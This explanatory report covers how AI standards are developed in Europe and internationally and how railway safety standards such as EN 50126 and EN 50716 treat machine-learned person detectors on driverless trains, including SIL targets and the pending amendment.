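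The plan has a two-step route for results that ought to end up in a TSI or a European Standard but are not ready or lack industry agreement. The System Pillar first publishes its own document, manufacturers use it to develop and test products, and the programme later submits an improved version to ERA or the standards bodies. For the detector, the first document might specify the situations it has to handle. A few years of trials would show which of them were badly chosen before CENELEC's members had to vote. The risk is that manufacturers will by then have built products around the first version and will resist any change.

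Whether a research result counts as mature depends on the organisation that receives it. ERA judges proposed changes to the TSIs with a pre-assessment template. For European Standards, the Commission and CEN-CENELEC help to assess the quality of the proposal, and the result must meet their expectations. The research team therefore needs to talk to the receiving organisation well before the submission date.

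Version 2.0 of the plan postpones the specifications for driverless trains (GoA3 and GoA4) until "after 2032", because the System Pillar doesn't have the resources to finish them within the current programme. Europe's Rail says the delay reflects the sector's priorities. If the specifications go to CENELEC, that date is only for proposing a standard. A standard proposed in 2033 would appear around 2039 if it took the current average of six years.

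Meanwhile, the research continues in R2DATO, the programme's project on automated train operation. Its partners, including Deutsche Bahn, the Swiss railway SBB, Alstom and Siemens, collected situations in which a driverless train meets an unexpected obstacle or event on or near the track. They selected 59 for evaluation and produced 21 detailed descriptions, according to Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2025). A committee could use this list as a starting point for a test method because competing manufacturers and several railways have already agreed on it.

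Results can also remain inside the programme. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) sets out safety requirements for three modules of the automated driving system, while a separate team deals with perception. Somebody has to add the requirements to the specification for the whole system, but the analysts didn't know whether anyone had planned this work or set aside resources for it. Without it, the requirements could stay in a project report that no standards committee has reason to read.

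### Governments that supply a first draft

The British government got a text into a European standard much faster. On 31 January 2025, it published a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles for the cyber security of AI. It intended from the start to offer the code to ETSI. That April, ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code. By January 2026, the specification had become a full European Standard, EN 304 223.

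The work went quickly partly because the government had already consulted the public and written a complete text, and partly because companies, universities and public authorities can join ETSI directly, without a national mirror committee sending them to a working group. Direct membership makes ETSI the most accessible of the three European organisations for a university that can afford to join, although national standards bodies still vote on a European Standard at the end.

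However, the Commission asked only CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission reportedly left ETSI out because it thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate it. A manufacturer that follows ETSI's EN 304 223 has good evidence of its security practices but no presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard also deals with attacks, such as tampering with training data, so following it doesn't show that a detector will spot a person at dusk when nobody has attacked it.

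The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, began piloting what it calls zero drafts in 2025. NIST chooses a subject, invites comments from anyone and writes a preliminary text, which it offers to a standards organisation as a starting point. Researchers can take part without joining a committee, paying a fee or accepting confidentiality rules, and they can do so before companies and countries have settled their positions.

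In 2025, NIST published outlines for two such texts, one on documenting datasets and AI models and one on testing and evaluating AI systems. Before either can become a standard, NIST has to finish the draft and a standards organisation has to accept the project. The organisation's members can then rewrite the text, and they may have good reason to, since a text that one government has prepared tends to suit that country's law and industry.

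### Who sits on JTC 21?

Large companies have an advantage on most of these routes. A company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each of them and send people to several mirror committees, whereas a university normally sends people to only one. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries, who all had the same line manager, expressed very similar opinions, giving the appearance of consensus.

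CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who described themselves, or whom others clearly described, as part of the committee, and added a few from conference pages and similar material. It found 143:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
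| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one person on the list, while Microsoft and IBM had four each. It is less clear whose interests the consultants represent, because they don't have to disclose this publicly.

The list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and the list missed 57 of them, corporations and consultancies could have made up between 39 and 68 per cent of the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but one is hard to rule out, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise the role than a civil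 servant does.

The Commission has given different answers about whether industry is in the majority. In January 2025, it acknowledged that industry still was, and called this a natural feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026, it told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness task group sent in March 2025.

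Both counts could be right, since membership changes and the counts use different categories. A self-employed consultant might count as independent in the questionnaire and as a consultancy in the LinkedIn search. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform. The Commission had no official statistics.

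National committees show a similar pattern to the LinkedIn search. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry has more than half the seats on the French and British AI committees and 30 of the 52 on the Dutch one. Academics have 18 per cent of the seats in France and about a fifth in Britain, a larger share than civil society, which has only two of the 89 British members.

Committees need members who know how detectors work in practice, and the Commission already thinks that JTC 21 has too few technical experts, so industry's large share is not in itself a fault. But companies also help to choose the tests that their products will have to pass. An expert who worked at both levels said that companies lobbied for international AI standards to contain recommendations rather than requirements, because requirements cost them money. The same expert described a big push from American technology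 companies to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management under the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of work on the European alternative by more than a year.

This matters even more for railways, because CENELEC takes most of its standards from the international level. As of December 2023, 81 per cent of CENELEC's standards were adopted from IEC, while only 35 per cent of CEN's were adopted from ISO. A researcher who waits for the European stage may find that IEC has already made the main choices.

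JTC 21 set up the inclusiveness task group in January 2023 on the initiative of ETUC and Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies. CEN-CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization ‘Inclusiveness’ Newsletter* describes the group's purpose as finding ways to reach the relevant stakeholders. The group has proposed measures to make participation easier and publishes a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers by early 2026.

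The EU also funds four organisations that represent small companies, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standardisation. They can take part in the discussions but have no vote. Their average annual grants, which cover all subjects, not just AI, range from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. None of the four represents academic researchers, who therefore have no permanent office in Brussels to follow drafts for them.

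### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 about the secrecy of the AI standards work. It wanted minutes and affiliations to be published, and consultants to name their clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

European Ombudsman Anjinho put 13 questions to the Commission in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the court rulings that make cited standards part of EU law. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting. But it said it could not supply the experts' affiliations, because the internal platform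 shows only which national standards body appointed each person.

The complainant had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that the same requirement would exclude companies that sell AI from the committee and deprive it of their knowledge. This is a good argument against copying the conflict-of-interest rule but a poor one against disclosure, because experts could name their employers and clients and still take part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model would need assessment.

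Anjinho was not satisfied on transparency. On 30 April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that the Court of Justice had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The 2024 judgment therefore leaves open whether the public has a right to see these documents. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

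Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and issued a series of non-binding suggestions, which her office announced two days later.

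Legislation could still bring the change. The Commission's proposal for a new standardisation regulation includes requirements on transparency and inclusivity, according to Adach. Until it becomes law, a researcher who wants to know who is arguing against a test method has to join the committee, and even members can't tell from the committee's list whom each expert works for.

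## Which standards apply to AI?

As of July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 documents and was working on 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was working on 35, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal.

Few of these documents would help an assessor decide whether a driverless train can run. Many only define terms or give advice, and those that set requirements mostly cover a company's procedures. By late 2026, only EN 18286 gave a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and it also covers procedures.

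### The international standards

ISO/IEC 22989:2022 defines the basic concepts and terms of AI, and ISO/IEC 23053:2022 gives a framework for describing systems that use machine learning. Organizations using these standards only have to adopt the vocabulary. An assessor can check that a manufacturer uses the terms correctly, but this doesn't measure how well the manufacturer's system works.

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 demands much more. A company has to set up a management system for AI, with policies, responsibilities, planning and regular reviews, and select controls from an annex. Outside auditors can check this and certify the company, but not its products. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the auditors' own organisations. Because companies select their own controls, two certified manufacturers may test their detectors in very different ways.

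Two related documents contain only guidance. ISO/IEC 23894:2023 covers managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005:2025 covers assessing how an AI system affects people and society. A company can choose how closely to follow them, because they contain no requirements for an assessor to check.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality. Part 3, published in 2024, sets requirements for managing data quality, according to *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2025), CEN's entry for an enquiry on adopting the text in Europe. Using Part 3 alone, an assessor can check whether a manufacturer has a process for finding gaps in its training images, but not whether those images include enough people in dark coats at dusk.

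ISO/IEC 5338:2023 describes the processes in an AI system's life cycle, and ISO/IEC 8183:2023 does the same for data. Developers compare their work with these processes, and an assessor can check whether any are missing, such as monitoring the detector after trains enter service.

The standards on measurement and testing deal most directly with the AI product itself. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 covers the treatment of unwanted bias. SC 42 is still drafting the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI and a broader edition of ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring performance. Testing services already use some of the published documents. *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of slides from BSI's certification business, lists the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 4213 and the 2021 edition of ISO/IEC 24029-1 among the sources of BSI's metrics.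 An assessor can check such a measurement by repeating it, but also needs a pass mark to decide whether the result is good enough. General standards like these leave the pass mark for others to set.

SC 42 and its partner committee at IEC have not finished the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on functional safety, and the existing report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sets no requirements. An assessor therefore has no SC 42 requirement to apply to a machine-learned component in a safety function.

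### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of the product it belongs to or its purpose. The first category covers AI that is a product regulated by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. AI in medical devices is a common example. The second category covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement.

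In July 2026, the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience does not count. A detector that triggers a train's brakes would meet this test, but software that calculates the most energy-efficient speed would not.

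The Act leaves it to EU railway law to apply the high-risk requirements to trains. Those requirements are still a good guide to what European authorities will expect of a learned component whose failure can kill someone.

Articles 9 to 15 deal with the system itself. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that markets the system under its own name, to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test its safeguards. Article 10 requires training and test data to be suitable, including by being representative of the people and conditions the system will encounter. Article 11 requires technical documentation, Article 12 automatic recording of events, and Article 13 enough information for the organisation using the system to understand its output and its limits. Article 14 requires that people can supervise the system and override it when necessary. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness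 and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to have the quality management system that EN 18286 describes.

These articles are general, and standards have to supply the detail. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes what the Act requires of them. It accepts that standards may not be able to set an accuracy metric and threshold for every high-risk system. Standards should instead require providers to show that their chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate and effective. A manufacturer that reported only its detector's average success rate would then have to justify that choice, and an assessor could ask how the detector performs at dusk.

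### The European standards and their status

JTC 21's standards follow the Act's articles closely. The table lists them beside the nearest international documents. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European Standard.

| Subject and article | Nearest international document | JTC 21 document | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (9) | ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
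| Datasets (10) | ISO/IEC 5259 series | prEN 18284 | In preparation |
| Bias (10) | ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | prEN 18283 | In preparation |
| Logging (12) | ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Transparency (13) | ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft complete; German edition dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight (14) | ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | prEN 18229-3 | In preparation |
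| Accuracy (15) | ISO/IEC 4213 (new edition in draft) | EN 18229-4 (planned) | Project began August 2026 |
| Robustness (15) | ISO/IEC 24029 series | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Project began August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (15) | ISO/IEC 27000 family, for IT in general | prEN 18282 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Quality management (17) | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | EN 18286:2026 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | ISO/IEC 42007 (draft) | prEN 18285 | In preparation |

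*AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated on 21 October 2026, confirms that all the requested standards except EN 18286 were still under development.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as product safety standards usually do. The provider identifies hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, then estimates the risks, reduces them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft requires objective criteria for this decision but sets no acceptable level of risk. An assessor could fail a manufacturer that set no limit for missed detections or exceeded its own limit, but would find it harder to fail one that set a lenient limit and stayed within it.

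The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is easier to check. The provider bases the level of traceability on the kinds of harm that could occur. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. After a death on the track, such logs could help investigators establish whether the detector missed the person.

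CEN's cybersecurity draft covers attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data, and adversarial attacks, where an attacker designs an input to fool the model. For each type of attack, it has clauses on prevention, detection and response. It also has clauses on testing, one of which covers assumptions about how much the attacker knows.

The dataset standard will also include measures of relevance and correctness, and CEN's description covers test data as well as training data. Including test data is useful because if a manufacturer's training and test images both lack people in dark coats, testing will not reveal the gap.

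The trustworthiness framework, EN 18229, is confusing because JTC 21 has reorganised it. It used to have two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. Now each of these five subjects has its own part. The risk management draft still refers to Part 1 by its old title. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the accuracy project's start date, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. DIN's entry for Part 2 is titled "Accuracy and robustness" but describes transparency.

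For the person detector, the accuracy and robustness parts probably matter most. They are among the furthest behind, so a research team with a new measure of missed detections still has time to influence them. JTC 21's draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, prEN 18281, is also worth reading because it is more directly relevant to a camera on a train.

According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report, CEN/CLC/TR 18347, on how the harmonised standards relate to one another and to the Act.

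As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for the Act's separate obligations for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It refers developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### Why JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

In January 2024, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) expected CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which would then become a harmonised standard. This was reasonable, since the standard had just come out and the AI Act was nearly finished. By September, however, JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

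The main obstacle was that, as JRC found, international AI standards tend to address risks to the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act addresses risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

Suppose a detector sometimes misses people in dark coats, and the manufacturer sells it for a line with little traffic. If the manufacturer considers only risks to itself, it will compare the cost of collecting more images with the likely cost of compensation and bad publicity, and it might decide to do nothing. Under the Act's approach, it has to start with the risk to the person on the track, who may die and gains nothing from the money saved. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI systems affect people, but it gives them much more freedom in how they respond to the results.

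An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 looks at how an organisation governs its AI, while one using EN 18286 looks at whether the provider's procedures keep each of its AI systems in compliance with the Act. Naderi and colleagues compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and found nothing in the international standard on a strategy for complying with the law, on reporting serious incidents or on communicating with authorities. EN 18286 also defines quality in terms of regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the general standard ISO 9000 defines it in terms of the requirements of customers and other interested parties.

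They also found that the two standards overlap heavily in leadership, planning, support, documentation and performance evaluation. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has much of the organisation it needs and mainly has to add evidence about each product. BSI sells certification and benefits if companies want both standards, but the missing items are easy to check against the text of Article 17.

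According to estimates in the slides, an auditor could assess a provider whose systems are not high-risk against about 47 per cent of the clauses in EN 18286 as written, and another 37 per cent with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16 per cent would have little content without the legal duties. A train manufacturer to which Article 17 doesn't directly apply would be in a similar position if it chose to use the standard.

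Documents such as ISO/IEC 23894 contain only guidance. The JRC points out that such texts cannot give a presumption of conformity, because they have no requirements that a product could meet.

International standards still have advantages. A manufacturer that sells trains in Europe and Japan would rather test its detector once than twice. SC 42 can draw on experts from many more countries than JTC 21, and several of its standards were ready before JTC 21 had a draft. The Commission also prefers international standards when they fit the law.

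The case for European texts is strongest where a standard has to reflect a political decision. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, a journal article, notes that the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, unlike other EU product safety rules. Countries outside the EU have not agreed to the Act's balance between those rights and other interests and have no reason to write it into an international standard.

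JTC 21's logging draft combines the two approaches. Users must apply parts of the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and the European text adds what the Act requires. JRC suggested a similar arrangement for transparency, based on ISO/IEC 12792. This division of work also seems right for measurement. A missed detection is the same event in Osaka and Munich, so laboratories in both cities can count it the same way, even if their authorities disagree about how many misses are acceptable.

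### The new dates and the time companies need

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Late standards were one reason for the change. CEN and CENELEC had already missed an April 2025 deadline before the one in August. According to the regulation's opening recitals, the delay, together with slow preparations by national authorities, had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

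Postponement helps only if companies have enough time between the publication of a standard and the date the law applies. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) conducted in-depth interviews with 23 European organisations about how they were preparing. The organisations develop AI applications in different sectors and include the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The researchers were especially interested in start-ups and small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer people to read and apply standards.

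Interviews of this kind are good for uncovering practical problems that a committee might not think of. They cannot establish how common a problem is or what compliance costs on average, because 23 leading organisations are too few and too atypical. Kilian and colleagues also published their study in March 2025, seven months before the first AI Act standard reached its enquiry. The companies could describe their expectations of the standards and their experience with others, but none had applied a finished AI Act standard. Now that EN 18286 is available, researchers could record how much time and money companies actually spend on applying it.

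EN 18286 took 50 weeks from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. If the three drafts from May 2026 move at the same pace, the Commission could cite them in May 2027, almost seven months before the first of the new dates. By then the Commission's standardisation request will have expired, unless the Commission extends it. CEN and CENELEC could save some time by skipping the formal vote.

The accuracy and robustness standards have less room for delay. Their drafters can reuse work from the old Part 2, but may still need a year from August 2026 to produce a draft for enquiry. If they do, and the standards then move at EN 18286's pace, citation would follow in July 2028. By then, the Act's requirements would have applied to providers of systems listed in Annex III for more than seven months, and manufacturers of regulated products would have about two weeks left to apply the standards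 before the requirements covered them too.

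## Which standards govern railway safety, and what do they say about machine learning?

Railways had safety standards long before anyone wrote standards for AI, and an assessor will apply those older standards to a driverless train. They cover how engineers look for hazards, how often a safety function may fail and how to develop its software. The software standard has an entry on machine learning, which advises against using it for any function with a safety integrity level (SIL).

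### The European family and its IEC counterparts

The four main standards come from CENELEC, and each has a counterpart at IEC.

| European standard | Subject | IEC counterpart | Use for the driverless train |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50126, in two parts | Reliability, availability, maintainability and safety throughout a system's life | IEC 62278 | Finding the hazards and setting a target for each safety function |
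| EN 50716 | Software for signalling and for trains | IEC 62279, based on the older EN 50128 | Developing the software that detects people and triggers the brakes |
| EN 50129 | Safety-related electronics for signalling | IEC 62425 | Building the safety case |
| EN 50159 | Safety-related messages sent over a network | IEC 62280 | Getting the brake command to the brakes intact |

EN 50126 provides the framework for the others. It divides a system's life into twelve phases, from the first concept to decommissioning. Engineers begin by describing the train and the line, looking for hazards and estimating the risks. In phase 4 they turn the results into requirements for the whole system, and in phase 5 they divide these among its parts. The later phases include design, manufacture, acceptance, operation and maintenance.

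EN 50716 replaced two standards, EN 50128 for signalling software and EN 50657 for software on board trains, after CENELEC approved it on 30 October 2023. The same rules now cover a detector on a train and a signalling computer beside the track, but not fixed power supply installations, according to iTeh Standards. Unusually for a standard, EN 50716 is free to read online, in a copy published by the Norwegian electrotechnical body, NEK. The copy is marked with the case number of the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on access to harmonised standards. That case concerned toys, but the ruling seems to have led to free access to this railway standard as well.

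EN 50129 sets requirements for the electronics and the safety case. In the 2018 edition, a safety case contains a definition of the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, references to the safety cases of related systems, and a conclusion. There is now a newer edition. Its entry in the Greek standards catalogue (CENELEC, *Railway Application*, 2026) gives the stage code for a published standard and the date 15 May 2026, but it is still labelled "Draft".

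The new edition of EN 50129 concentrates on phases 4 to 10 of EN 50126, from system requirements to acceptance. CENELEC wrote it for safety authorities as well as suppliers and assessors, but it does not define an approval process for the authorities. It covers signalling, and a camera system that detects people on the track isn't obviously signalling equipment. A manufacturer may therefore have to persuade the assessor that EN 50129 is a suitable model for the system's safety case.

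EN 50159 deals with problems in messages sent between computers. A message may get lost, arrive late, arrive twice or change on the way, and on an open network someone may forge it. The standard sets out defences such as sequence numbers, time stamps and codes that reveal corrupted data. These defences matter even when the detector works, because recognising a person doesn't protect them if the brake command never arrives.

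CENELEC takes most of its standards from IEC, but IEC based its railway standard IEC 62278, published in 2002, on CENELEC's EN 50126, published in 1999. Anyone who wants to change how railway standards treat learned components should therefore probably start at CENELEC.

### How EU law decides whether a risk is acceptable

A manufacturer can follow all four standards and still need permission to run the train. Regulation 402/2013, the EU's common safety method for risk assessment, applies when a company makes a significant change to the railway, and removing the driver surely counts as one. The company must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. The French railway safety authority, EPSF, explains the three ways to show this in *Conditions for authorising the use of systems incorporating machine learning algorithms* (2023).

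The company can follow a recognised code of practice, which is often a standard, or compare its system with a similar one that has proved safe in the same conditions. If neither is possible, it has to estimate the risk explicitly and compare the result with a target. A manufacturer can combine all three methods for a new train. It might use a code of practice for the brake computer and compare the doors with those of an existing train. For the learned detector, there is no recognised code of practice and hardly any comparable train in service, so the manufacturer has to estimate the risk explicitly. EPSF considers this method especially useful for disruptive innovations and sees its use growing.

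The regulation sets two design targets for electronic systems. If a function's failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, the company need not reduce the risk further once the function fails at most once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). A company may use a less strict target if it can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall.

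This last provision may matter a great deal for the person detector. Trains need a long distance to stop, so a driver who sees someone on the track often can't prevent a collision. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a detector doesn't need to meet the standard target to be as safe as the driver it replaces. But the manufacturer would need good data on how drivers perform, including how often they see a person in time at dusk.

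The train also has to comply with the Technical Specifications for Interoperability (TSIs) and any applicable national rules. In 2023, EPSF found no requirements on machine learning in either the TSIs or the national rules that applied in France, so a manufacturer could comply with both without showing that its detector works.

Several independent organisations check the work. An assessment body examines how the company has applied the common safety method and writes a safety assessment report. A notified body checks the train against the TSIs. EN 50716 also requires an assessor for the software. Either the EU's railway agency (ERA) or a national authority such as EPSF then decides whether to authorise the train.

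The authorisation covers a complete vehicle or fixed installation, so a manufacturer cannot get a person detector approved separately and sell it for use on all trains. A detector that is good enough for a slow train with strong brakes may not be good enough for a fast one.

### From an accident to a SIL

If a train hits someone walking along the track, the hazard is that the train kept moving towards a person it should have detected. Engineers therefore define a safety function that, within the ODD, detects any person in the train's path and applies the emergency brake in time. They must then decide how often this function may fail.

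EN 50126-2, the part of EN 50126 on safety, links each SIL to a range of tolerable failure rates:

| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | The upper limit means one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to less than 10⁻⁸ | About 11,400 years of continuous operation |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to less than 10⁻⁷ | About 1,140 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to less than 10⁻⁶ | About 114 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻⁵ | About 11 years |

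The accident would typically kill one person, so it counts as critical, and the regulation sets a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 2. But that target covers the detector, the network and the brakes together. If the engineers allot half of it to the detector, the detector's limit is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which requires SIL 3.

A car stuck on a level crossing is worse, because the collision could derail the train and kill many passengers. The target is then 10⁻⁹ per hour, at the strict end of SIL 4, and a rate of half that is ruled out. The engineers would probably look for a second, independent safeguard, such as sensors at the crossing, so that safety doesn't depend on the camera alone.

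They can also take into account that people are rarely on the track. If a train meets someone in its path once in every 1,000 hours of operation, and the detector misses one person in 10,000, the train will hit someone at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A detector that misses one person in 100 would be a hundred times too dangerous. The result depends heavily on the assumed number of encounters, which the assessor can dispute and which will be different for a line beside a school.

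Engineers can use failure records for a circuit board's parts to estimate how often the board will fail. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults exist from the first day, and it fails whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. The railway standards therefore use the SIL to determine which development techniques engineers should use, rather than requiring a calculated failure rate for software, on the assumption that more rigorous work leaves fewer faults.

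A learned component doesn't fit this division well. Its mistakes are built in, like other software faults, but engineers usually describe them with statistics, such as the proportion of people it misses in a test. *Missing the Mark* (2024), a consultancy's paper on AI in railway signalling, asks whether SILs and tolerable failure rates are still useful for such systems. They still help in deciding how safe the train has to be, but it is much less clear that the techniques attached to each SIL will make a learned component that safe.

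### How EN 50716 grades machine learning

Annex A of EN 50716 lists development techniques in tables, with a grade for each safety integrity level (SIL). "M" means a technique is mandatory. "HR" means highly recommended, and developers who don't use the technique must explain in writing what they use instead. "R" is a weaker recommendation, and a dash means no recommendation for or against. "NR" means not recommended, and developers who use the technique anyway must give their reasons in the software quality assurance plan or a document linked to it.

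Table A.3 covers software architecture, and machine learning is number 13 of its 19 entries. SILs 1 and 2 always have the same grade, as do SILs 3 and 4. "Basic Integrity" is the level below SIL 1.

| Technique in Table A.3 | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive programming (checking for abnormal data or behaviour) | - | HR | HR |
| Diverse programming (separately written versions of the same program) | - | R | HR |
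| Safety bag (an independent monitor that blocks unsafe actions) | - | R | R |
| Fully defined interface | HR | HR | M |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | - | NR | NR |
| **Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning** | **-** | **NR** | **NR** |

The NR grade does not ban machine learning. Backward and forward recovery, two ways of continuing after a fault, also have an NR for every SIL. But the grade puts a manufacturer in a weak position. The standard lists approved combinations of techniques, none of which includes machine learning. If developers use an approved combination, the assessor has to accept the choice and can check only whether they applied it correctly. If they can justify a different set, the assessor "may find this acceptable". The manufacturer of a learned detector therefore needs both a convincing argument and an assessor willing to take responsibility for accepting it.

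Other parts of the standard may be even harder to satisfy. Traceability, which means following each requirement through the design to the finished software, is mandatory for SIL 3 and 4. A manufacturer can argue for using a technique that is not recommended, but it can't leave out a mandatory one. With a trained network, developers could at best trace a requirement to a set of training images, such as images of people in dark coats.

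The standard also highly recommends measuring how much of the code the tests have run. A typical neural network does the same calculations on every image, so one picture of an empty track will run nearly all of its code. The developers could therefore get an excellent coverage figure without testing any pictures of people.

Annex C, which gives guidance and sets no requirements, has a section on machine learning. It describes four problems that might not be solvable with existing techniques or those under development:

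- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse
- checking that the software has learned the right function
- dealing with small changes to an image that completely change the result

The annex also covers the conventional code around the model. If a learned function needs a SIL, the developers would have to write the model's code and the training algorithm to the relevant requirements too. This could be expensive, since most teams train their networks with large open-source libraries that were not developed under a railway standard.

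The NR grade is older than today's image recognition. EN 50128, the 2011 standard for signalling software, gave the same grades to "Artificial Intelligence – Fault Correction", which means using AI to handle faults while a system is running. EN 50716 kept the grades but extended the entry to machine learning in general. The guidance in IEC 61508, the functional safety standard for all industries, was slightly more lenient. According to Milburn and Erskine (2019), it made no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and advised against it only at higher levels.

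### What the draft amendment would change

In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, called prA1, for an enquiry that ended on 26 June. The draft would leave all the grades for machine learning unchanged. BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, the British notice of the original proposal, says this is because no mature and widely accepted standards exist for verifying and validating machine learning in safety-critical fields such as railways. The working group therefore found it difficult to refer to such standards or make the provisions less restrictive.

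The amendment mainly clarifies which uses of AI the grades apply to. Under the new text, Table A.3 is for functions that run while the railway is in service. It does not directly apply to support tools, writing source code, or producing application data, such as the track layout that engineers load into a signalling system.

Developers could use such tools for many tasks, and the draft mentions generating code from a written specification, creating test cases and comparing test results with the expected ones. A new note confirms that AI can be part of tools in any of the standard's three classes, which range from simple editors to programs whose output ends up in the finished software. The existing rules for each class still apply.

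Because suppliers of cloud-based tools may change the underlying model at any time, the draft also recommends that developers consider keeping local copies and recording the versions of models and datasets. Otherwise they might be unable to reproduce their work years later, when they have to correct a fault.

An engineer could therefore use a language model to draft code for the train's brake computer, but the standard would still advise against a learned detector on the same train. The two cases differ because other engineers can read, analyse and test the drafted code before anyone relies on it, as they would a colleague's code. They can also test the detector, but they can't find its mistakes by reading its parameters.

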